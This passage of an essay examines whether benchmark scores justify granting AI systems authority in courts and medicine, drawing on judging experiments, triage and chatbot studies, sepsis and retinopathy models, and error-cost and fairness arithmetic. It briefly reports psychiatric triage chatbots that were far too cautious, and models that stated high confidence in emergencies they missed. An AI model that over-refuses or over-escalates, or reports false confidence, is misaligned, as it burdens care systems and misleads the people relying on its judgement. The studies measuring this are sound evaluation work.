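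The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks published in specialist journals or released by companies without peer review, and a hospital or court might well want to use one of these. And a count of common weaknesses doesn't show that any particular benchmark is invalid. When Bean and colleagues applied their own checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, they judged it generally valid for grade-school mathematics but were more cautious about using its scores to support claims about logical reasoning.

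Premise 1 can therefore hold when the role needs only the narrow competence that the benchmark measures. Institutions go wrong when they label the score as a measure of a broader competence than the benchmark's tasks test.

### Separating ability from size

Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to address part of this problem statistically. Psychologists have long used latent factor models, which explain scores on many tests by a few hidden abilities. If people who do well on one verbal test also do well on others, the model explains their scores by a hidden verbal ability plus some measurement error on each test.

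When researchers apply the method to language models, the strongest hidden "ability" it finds largely reflects model size, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Computer scientists have a rival method based on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its performance. But it makes no allowance for measurement error, so it treats quirks of particular benchmarks as abilities.

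Kearns combines the two. In simplified form, for model *i* and benchmark *j*:

ability of *i* = effect of size + whatever size does not explain

score of *i* on *j* = weight of that ability in *j* × ability of *i* + measurement error

In this model, size affects the scores only through the abilities. Kearns fitted it to results from a public leaderboard of language models. After adjusting for complexity, it fitted better than the ordinary latent factor model, and it removed the factor that had stood in for size. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law method did.

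Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which defenders of cutoffs can cite, but part of that pattern comes from size. Two systems of similar size could both fit the pattern and still differ in the skill that a particular job needs. Kearns's method could help an institution detect that difference if several benchmarks already test the skill. It cannot recover an ability that none of them tests, and a court could not use it to determine which ability judging requires.

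### A war-crimes appeal

The disagreement about what to measure in a judge is older than computers. Legal formalists think a judge should only apply the law to the facts. Legal realists reply that judges also respond to fairness, policy and circumstance, and some realists think judges are right to do so. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, have run language models through two experiments that other scholars designed to find out which description fits real judges.

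In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then among the most advanced, a simulated appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes. The legal issue was whether the prosecution had to prove that the commander "specifically directed" support toward the crimes. The model received the same kind of file as 31 US federal judges in an earlier study: the trial judgment, agreed facts, briefs from both sides, the statute and one precedent.

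The files differed in their precedent and their defendant. Half contained a precedent that did not require specific direction, which favored upholding the conviction, and half contained one that did, which favored reversal. The defendant was either a regretful Croat who had later helped lead a reconciliation commission or an unrepentant Serb who had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Neither man's later conduct was relevant to the legal issue.

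The human judges gave the precedent little weight, on average, and ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, much like law students who had done the same exercise. Other language models mostly did the same. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o into deciding like a federal judge but failed.

*Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016), which reports the original experiment, describes the precedent as weak. An experienced judge might reasonably give a weak precedent little weight, so this result does not clearly show that the machine performed better. Ruling more kindly for a likeable defendant is much harder to excuse, which makes the experiment clearer evidence about the handling of sympathy than about the handling of precedent.

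### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

*Silicon Formalism*, by Posner and Saran, uses a more ordinary dispute and a newer model, GPT-5. It repeats an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), which tested 61 federal judges. In the case, a passenger suffers severe injuries while a friend is driving. The court has put the passenger's pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

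The answer depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a rule, under which the court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters wrote the materials so that, on the precedents, this should mean the state where both parties live. They also varied which party was more sympathetic, down to making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. Leaving sympathy aside, there were four versions:

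| Court | Accident in | Both parties live in | Correct law | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | $250,000 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | $250,000 |

Each judge had 50 minutes, briefs from both sides, and the full text of every authority the briefs cited. The judges chose the correct law 52 percent of the time. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each chose it in 100 percent of runs. The only models that did worse than the judges were some older ones without the step-by-step reasoning of newer models, and the gap was slight. Sympathy swayed neither GPT-5 nor, in this case, the judges.

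This is a fairly strong test by the standards of the Bean review. It has a human baseline on the same materials, a stated definition of error, and a built-in check for an irrelevant influence. But it covers a very small part of judging, because a previous judge has already found the facts and only one legal question remains.

### What 52 percent could mean

With two possible answers, a score of 52 percent is close to what a judge would get by tossing a coin, but a judge who followed a fixed rule could score nearly the same. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in both Wyoming versions and wrong in both South Dakota ones. A judge who always chose Nebraska law, so that the injured passenger got full compensation, would also be right in two of the four versions. Given equal numbers of each version, all three judges would score about 50 percent.

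There are signs of both other patterns. In a blog summary of the experiment, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to follow the accident's location instead, and that judges showed some bias toward plaintiffs under both approaches. Neither pattern explains every judge's decision. If all the judges had followed the accident's location, they would have scored 100 percent in Wyoming and zero in South Dakota, but Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the rule constrained judges more than the standard. Each judge also decided only one version of the case, so we can't tell from the experiment whether any particular judge would have been consistent across several.

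GPT-5's score is easier to interpret because none of these shortcuts yields 100 percent. To get every version right, a system has to switch from the accident's location to the parties' home when the court changes, unless it already knows the answers from published work. The result is good evidence that GPT-5 can identify and apply the governing doctrine in this kind of case, but concluding that it is a better judge requires a further argument.

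### A better judge or a different kind of judge

Posner and Saran, following the original experimenters, count any departure from the law as an error. They point out that this may be unfair to judges applying South Dakota's standard. A judge who thinks the place of the accident matters more than the parties' home may be using the discretion that a phrase like "most significant relationship" allows. Besides one court using a rule and the other a standard, one looks to the place of the accident and the other to the parties' home. Comparing them therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of discretion from the effect of judges preferring one of those tests.

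Realists argue that judges sometimes depart from the letter of the law for moral or practical reasons, and that these departures help the law develop and keep public acceptance. If that is right, Posner and Saran write, a strictly formalist AI judge could endanger the rule of law. They leave the question open in *Judge AI*, suggesting that whether the model is a better or worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on long-standing puzzles in legal philosophy.

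In the lecture, Posner leaned toward "worse", partly because of the resemblance to law students, and asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would not, but their reasons may have little to do with formalism. Students have handled few cases, have never run a hearing and may miss things an experienced lawyer would spot. Knowing that a system follows precedent as students do doesn't tell us whether it shares those weaknesses.

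A formalist would say that a judge should not depart from the law. The Kansas legislature chose a cap, and a judge who avoids it because $250,000 seems too little has overruled the people who had the authority to choose. The parties also can no longer predict what a court will do, so they can't settle sensibly or buy the right insurance. Spamann and Klerman note that critics of the modern American approach to choosing between states' laws have long argued that open-ended standards leave room for biased decisions and that firm rules are more predictable.

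The two experiments also give the formalist some support. In the war-crimes appeal, the judges' departures favoured a likeable defendant over an unlikeable one on a question where likeability was irrelevant. Few realists would defend that. In the car-accident case, sympathy made no detectable difference, so the judges weren't bending the law to help whichever party seemed to deserve it. Some may have thought that an injured passenger should get full compensation, which is at least a recognisable idea of justice. Others got it wrong. Posner mentioned in his lecture that human judges in this case occasionally made factual or legal mistakes, and realism does not excuse those.

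The formalist reply works much better for Wyoming, where a judge who ignores the place of the accident has disobeyed a clear instruction, than for South Dakota. South Dakota's standard arguably permits a judge to give the place of the accident extra weight, so a formalist who calls that an error needs to show that the precedents rule it out.

For an institution, this means that 100 percent can support premise 1 if the named competence is applying settled doctrine to settled facts. It can't support the premise if the named competence is good judgement under an open standard, because the scoring assumes that each case has one right answer and counts every other answer as a failure. The institution has to choose between these before it looks at the score. (Whether even an ideal judge of either kind would have a right to rule is a separate question.)

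A better test of discretion would give the same judge, human or AI, many pairs of cases. Some pairs would differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the driver's occupation, and the decision should not change. Others would differ in something the standard makes relevant, such as how long the parties had lived in the state, and a large enough difference should sometimes change the decision. This could distinguish judgement from noise without requiring one correct answer to every case. People would still argue about which details are relevant, but they could do so before the test.

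### Checking whether a filing was on time

A more modest job in the same courthouse is checking whether each document arrived by its deadline. Under Rule 6 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the count of days begins on the day after the event that triggers it, includes weekends, and runs on to the next working day if it would end on a weekend or holiday.

Suppose a defendant receives a complaint on Thursday 5 November 2026 and has 21 days to answer. Day 21 is Thanksgiving, so the deadline moves to Friday 27 November, or to Monday 30 November if the state where the court sits makes that Friday a holiday. The calculation is fiddly, but it has one correct answer, so a clerk couldn't justify a different date as a matter of judgment.

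Bean and colleagues' checklist for benchmark authors is fairly easy to apply here. They recommend measuring the parts of a composite skill separately, which here are finding the triggering date in the file, choosing the right time limit, and counting. They also recommend tasks that represent the whole range of the work. The court could draw filings at random from its own records and add extra cases involving state holidays and late-night electronic submissions, which a person inventing questions might forget. Staff could then look at the errors to see which part of the job went wrong.

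Whether a test is fair depends on how the system will be used. Suppose a court is testing a system that often fails because it misreads faint date stamps on scanned paper. If staff will type in the dates themselves, those failures are irrelevant and the score understates the system's competence. If the system will work from the scans, reading the stamps is part of the job, and the court should count every failure.

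With these precautions, premise 1 is close to true for deadline-checking, but the narrower the competence, the less authority the score can help to justify. A court might also find that ordinary calendar software can count the days and that it needs AI only to read the file. Under Rule 6, a judge can extend the time for good cause, and can sometimes forgive a missed deadline if the delay was due to "excusable neglect", which is a standard much like "most significant relationship". A test of counting days gives no evidence about when to forgive a late filing, so the court could let the system flag late filings and leave a judge to decide whether to excuse them.

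## Whether performance on the test carries over to the job

Carry-over is the degree to which performance on a test predicts performance in the job. A court can test a deadline-checker on the court's old filings, so the test is almost the same as the job. Most benchmarks differ much more from the work, and premise 2 of the cutoff argument then needs its own evidence. A test can have good construct validity and still have poor carry-over. For example, a medical exam may measure very well whether someone knows which diseases cause which symptoms, but a high scorer may still be little help to patients, because diagnosis in a clinic starts with finding out what the symptoms are.

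*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that medical benchmarks use cases that someone has already put into words, although hospitals and vendors may cite the scores as if they also covered the stage before that. A person who types "I feel dizzy" into a chatbot has not said enough for anyone to judge the urgency. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a triage benchmark that includes such messages, the right response is to ask for the missing details and give brief safety precautions. If the person then mentions a skipped meal and a quick recovery, self-care advice might be enough, but weakness on one side of the body would make it an emergency.

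Test performance can also fail to carry over to the job even when the information is complete. Patients may be older or sicker than the people in the test, or the workplace may differ from the one the developers had in mind. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses in 11 Thai clinics used a Google system that checks photographs for diabetic eye disease. The system rejected 21 percent of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because nurses often took them in rooms that were not dark enough. The job can also change over time. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed which patients came in and what a fever was likely to mean. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

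### The Oxford chatbot study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested carry-over directly in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions without seeing the first three doctors' answers.

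Participants in three of the groups discussed the scenario with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the level of care about as well as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

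The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message left out some necessary information, and only 7 of those people supplied more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

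Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. On licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, the models usually met the human passing standard of about 60 percent. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on a condition while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the matching scenario right. When AI-simulated patients took the participants' place, they named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, more often than real people did, and their scores on a given scenario were unrelated to how well real people did on it.

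The ImageNet classifiers kept their ranking when their scores fell, but these three models did not clearly keep theirs. Command R+ did worst at naming conditions when it was given the whole scenario, at 90.8 percent, yet it mentioned a relevant condition in 73.2 percent of its conversations with people, the highest of the three. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that Command R+ was the best with real users. But a buyer could not have relied on the scores the models got on their own even to choose among the three.

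The participants were not ill, though, and worked from a paragraph about someone else's symptoms. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a description can include, so real patients might do better. They may also be frightened or confused, which would make them do worse.

### Where the sixty points went

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the Oxford data to estimate how much accuracy disappeared at each stage:

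| Who names the condition, and from what | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model, from the doctors' full scenario | 95% | |
| Model, from a single message in a patient's words | 83% | 12 points |
| Model, over a back-and-forth conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| The person, after the conversation | 34% | 30 points |

The split between the 12 and 19 points depends on which change the researchers make first, and they warn that the figures may not hold in other settings. But the table separates two problems that need different tests. Developers can reduce the first 31 points of error in a benchmark's prediction by writing benchmarks that use patients' own words and several turns of conversation. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the advice, which no set of conversations can show, so someone has to run a trial.

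Whether to blame the last 30 points on the users and credit the models with the 64 depends on the role. If the system's job is to advise the public, that job includes helping people pick the right suggestion out of several. The models offered about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of those were correct. If a hospital let the system assign the urgency itself, patients would no longer have to choose among its suggestions, so this source of error would largely go away. The hospital would still face the loss from 95 to 64, and patients could not overrule the system.

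### Newer models with real patients

The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, so all three models are old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit. A member of the team writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Those studies mostly test the models without users, so they cannot show whether the last 30 points have shrunk. A much larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, might help to settle this for another model. It compared people using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, with people using a search engine. According to its registry entry, the trial enrolled 6,360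 people and finished in July 2025.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a system that interviews patients itself. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, with 100 patients at a Boston clinic, who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asks questions to fill gaps in the information it has collected, then summarises that information so the patient can correct it. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, and its top three included it in 75 percent.

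This suggests that better interviewing can recover much of what the Oxford models lost in conversation, but the setting was easier. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, the study excluded mental health complaints, and patients had to have a computer and speak English as their main language. A doctor watched every chat, ready to stop it. The patients' own doctors also received AMIE's list before the appointment, so the list may have influenced some of the final diagnoses that the researchers compared it with.

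### Can chatbots recognise an emergency?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it had under-triaged 51.6 percent of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. They wrote 60 short case descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who thought the symptoms were not serious. The system had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

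The 51.6 percent is 33 responses out of 64, all from four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes called ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. Without the asthma cases, the rate would be 5 out of 32, or about 16 percent. In another test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, none of the system's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. The system seems to have trouble with patients who are getting worse but do not yet look like the textbook case.

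Some of the system's behaviour was erratic in ways an average score would hide. When a patient reported suicidal thoughts and had a particular method in mind, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case without lab results and in none of the 16 with normal lab results, although the results were irrelevant to the danger.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues suspected that much of the headline figure came from how the test asked for answers. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they gave the same vignettes to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under the original instructions, which required one of four letters and allowed no questions, the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes 17 percent of the time. When the researchers rewrote the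 cases in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50 percent. When the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a letter, the rate was 21 percent.

In the free-text test, every answer that counted as under-triage had been scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". When the researchers read these answers, they found that the models typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The four-level scale has no level for this advice. A clinician who reviewed a sample also disagreed that the emergency department was the only right answer for the asthma patient, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues hold that no experienced clinician would delay such a case.

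The rebuttal acknowledges its limits. It collected fresh answers in each format, so it can't show how much the advice itself changed and how much only the scoring did. It also drops an earlier version's claim that natural conversation rescues the models' performance. But its result is still awkward for anyone who wants to set a cutoff, because a hospital that required a system to recognise 80 percent of emergencies would have passed these six models, taken together, with the original instructions and failed them with free text.

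Two other 2026 studies produced lower figures on different illnesses. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots under-triaged few psychiatric emergencies but were far too cautious elsewhere. In 97 percent of all their errors, they recommended care that was too urgent. The chatbots also reported high confidence in every emergency they under-triaged, so a reviewer could not have used stated confidence to find the mistakes. The other study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), covered respiratory questions.

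| Systems | Urgent cases tested | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 64 responses, asthma and ketoacidosis | 51.6% |
| Six general-purpose models | The same four vignettes, three formats | 17%, 21% or 50% |
| 15 chatbots | 415 responses, psychiatric emergencies | 5.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 responses, high-risk respiratory | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 responses, high-risk respiratory | 16% |
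| Grok 4.1 | 50 responses, high-risk respiratory | 22% |

These rates are not comparable enough to rank the systems, and they don't show how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to raise a false alarm. In the first three rows, the patient also never got to answer a question, which weakens those results as evidence about the job. Ramaswamy and colleagues think real use would go worse because real people under-report their symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask people for what they left out, and 37 percent of the free-text answers in their test did contain a direct question. Both arguments are plausible, and the Oxford transcripts and the AMIE study suggest that the outcome depends on how well the system asks questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing this with scripted replies, so that a model can ask its questions before anyone scores its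 decision.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off in 2020 was the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had adopted. It came with patient-record software from Epic, the country's largest supplier, and used the data in each patient's record to score their risk of sepsis. Epic had reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 on a common measure, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't; random scores would give 0.5.

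In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 percent of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Epic objected that a hospital has to tune the model before using it. If so, a new hospital could not predict how well the model would work there from Epic's figures for other hospitals alone.

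In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

The antibiotics matter because a doctor who orders them often suspects an infection already. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Epic's model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole hospital stay and 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and it did about as well as chance on those made before doctors had started to act. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) makes the general point that a model can score well by picking up traces of what clinicians already think,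 and that those traces are missing when a hospital most needs a warning. Before deploying a model, a hospital should find out which information its performance depends on and whether that information will exist in time.

### Choosing candidates

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues generalize from histories like this one in *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. They argue that people should use benchmarks only to find candidate methods or models, never to justify deployment. They want more prospective studies, which follow a system's performance on new patients as they arrive, and policies that reward developers for running them.

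Their reasons are that many systems with strong accuracy on past data have failed in practice, and that others with modest benchmark scores have clearly helped patients. The first supports their conclusion directly. The second counts slightly against it, because a hospital that picks its candidates by benchmark score would have rejected some of those useful systems. Any screen will reject some useful systems, and the hospital would never find out which ones.

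In their ICML abstract, they write that benchmarks often reveal very little about deployment readiness. In another version, they wrote that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish deployment readiness". The milder claim is easier to defend because it allows that benchmarks may show whether a system is ready for jobs like checking deadlines.

### IDx-DR, a cutoff that worked

The best counterexample to scepticism about cutoffs is IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes if untreated. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images, largely because it had passed cutoffs that its makers and the FDA had fixed in advance. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist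 or recommends another screening in 12 months.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The developers froze the software beforehand. Existing staff at the sites, who had never photographed an eye before, took the photographs after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images to establish who had the disease.

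| Measure | Cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of patients with the disease whom the system referred | 85% | 87.2% |
| Specificity: share of patients without it whom the system cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The system also produced a result for 96.1 percent of patients, so its accuracy did not come from rejecting many difficult images. The accuracy figures cover the 819 people with complete data.

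The test was close to the job. The system has one narrow task with two possible outputs, and the trial tested it on the kind of patient it would later see, using photographs taken by the same kind of staff as on the job. The Thai clinics show how much this matters, since the task there was nearly the same and the photographs caused the trouble. Because the trial had separate cutoffs for missed disease and false alarms, the system could not make up for failing one by doing well on the other.

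Measured sensitivity also depends on the reference standard. Van der Heijden, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) ran IDx-DR on patients in a Dutch diabetes programme and compared it with human graders who used two classification systems. On the same photographs, its sensitivity was 91 percent by one system and 68 percent by the other. A cutoff of 85 percent is therefore meaningful only once everyone has agreed how to decide who has the disease. The reference standard for the FDA trial was set before the trial began, and it was based on better images than IDx-DR itself received.

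The IDx-DR case shows that an institution can sensibly grant authority based on performance thresholds set in advance. It gives much less support to granting authority based on a benchmark, because the FDA relied on a trial of the job itself. The agency also limited the authorization to what the trial had covered: adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with a particular camera.

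Later studies have mostly tested whether the system gets more people screened. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an immediate AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an exam, compared with 22 percent of the second. No accuracy score would have predicted this large benefit, which comes from patients not having to make another appointment. The trial did not measure whether anyone kept more of their sight.

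Uptake has been slow. Wu and colleagues (2023) found 15,097 claims for AI retinopathy screening of any brand in American insurance data from January 2018 to June 2023, in a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes. Routine use also produces little evidence about missed disease. A specialist examines the patients whom the system refers, so false alarms are discovered within weeks, but the patients it clears are not examined again for a year. To learn whether sensitivity is still near 87 percent, a clinic would have to send some of the cleared patients to a specialist too.

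## Whether one number can represent different kinds of error

The FDA trial of IDx-DR had one cutoff for missed disease and another for false alarms, but most benchmarks combine all errors into a single score. Premise 3 of the cutoff argument is that this score captures the errors that matter. If it doesn't, a system can reach the cutoff with few errors overall, even if most of them are dangerous.

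### Three ways to score 98 percent

Suppose a hospital tests triage systems on 10,000 past patients, of whom 200 had an emergency. The base rate, or share of patients with an emergency, is 2 percent. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when a system calls a patient urgent who has no emergency. A false negative, or miss, occurs when it fails to flag an emergency. Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that the system catches, and specificity is the share of other patients that it clears.

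System A misses 10 emergencies and raises 190 false alarms, while System B misses 190 and raises 10. The hospital could also use no software and classify every patient as non-urgent, which would miss all 200 emergencies. All three options make 200 errors, so each is 98 percent accurate. The last column of the table counts a miss as 100 and a false alarm as 1.

| | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Cost |
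|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 190 | 95% | 98.1% | 98% | 1,190 |
| System B | 190 | 10 | 5% | 99.9% | 98% | 19,010 |
| Nobody is urgent | 200 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 98% | 20,000 |
| Everybody is urgent | 0 | 9,800 | 100% | 0% | 2% | 9,800 |

By this count, labeling every patient urgent does about half as much harm as System B, despite being 2 percent accurate. No hospital should do this, because it doesn't sort patients at all. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* points out that over-triage takes staff and beds away from sicker patients and can worsen crowding. The 9,800th false alarm therefore does more harm than the first. A fixed weight per error is a simplification that works only while the errors are few enough not to interact.

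Accuracy also gives errors a fixed weight, counting a miss and a false alarm equally. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) note in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that a court using accuracy would treat a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release. They had an AI model survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two conferences without a medical focus, where more than half of the papers used it.

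Real systems can differ almost as much as A and B. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven language models the records of 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki and asked which patients needed admission. Qwen 3 agreed with the doctors on about 79 percent of the patients they had admitted and about 57 percent of those they had not. GPT-5 Instant agreed on fewer than 25 percent of the admitted patients and about 85 percent of the others. These models date from 2025, and because the doctors' decisions were the answer key, some of the models' apparent errors may have been the doctors'. But a hospital that replaced Qwen 3 with GPT-5 Instant would go from admitting too many patients to sending too many home.

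### When to act on a predicted risk

Many systems produce a probability instead of a yes or no, and somebody then has to decide how high a risk is high enough to act on. Let *p* be the chance that a patient has an emergency, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If the hospital treats the patient as urgent, the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. The standard rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out for any number of options, is to choose whichever has the lower expected cost. So the hospital should treat the patient as urgent when

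*p* × C_FN ≥ (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

With costs of 1 and 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 percent.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad someone considers a miss relative to a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20 percent. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Anyone who picks a threshold weighs the two errors in the same way, even if they never made the comparison deliberately.

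All this assumes that the risks are calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 100 patients given a risk of 1 percent have an emergency. If a system gives a risk of half a percent to patients whose true risk is 5 percent, the hospital will send home people it meant to see at once.

The 1 percent threshold determines which patients a system flags, while the cutoff in the cutoff argument, such as 90 percent on a benchmark, determines which systems qualify. A hospital could sensibly require a very high score from a system and then have it flag patients at 1 percent risk, even though 99 out of 100 patients at exactly that risk would be false alarms.

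Changing the threshold for flagging patients also changes the system's score. Systems A and B could in principle be the same program with two thresholds. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, and the formula gives a threshold of 50 percent when both are equally bad, so a calibrated system is most accurate at that threshold. A vendor seeking a high accuracy score would therefore choose 50 percent, while a hospital that considers a miss a hundred times worse than a false alarm would want 1 percent. The hospital should state how much worse it considers a miss before the test and have every vendor set the threshold accordingly.

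### Refusing people who would have repaid

In lending, it also matters how the errors differ between groups of people. Suppose a lender refuses every applicant its system predicts will default. A false positive is a refusal of someone who would have repaid, and a false negative is a loan to someone who defaults. Precision is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that a fair risk score might have to meet. For a lender with two groups of applicants, they would be:

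- **Calibration within groups.** Of the applicants given a 20 percent risk, 20 percent default in each group.
- **Balance among people who repay.** Their average risk score is the same in both groups.
- **Balance among people who default.** Their average risk score is also the same in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups default at equal rates. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the score, so it applies to a human loan officer's scores as well as an AI system's.

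*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Its example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was right equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 percent of white defendants, so a label that was right equally often for both groups had to produce some imbalance in the errors.

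The reason is an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier. With *p* now standing for a group's base rate,

false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false-negative rate).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates have to differ. The base rate and the false-negative rate determine how many future defaulters the lender refuses, and precision then determines how many good borrowers it refuses along with them. The false-positive rate is that number of good borrowers divided by all the good borrowers in the group.

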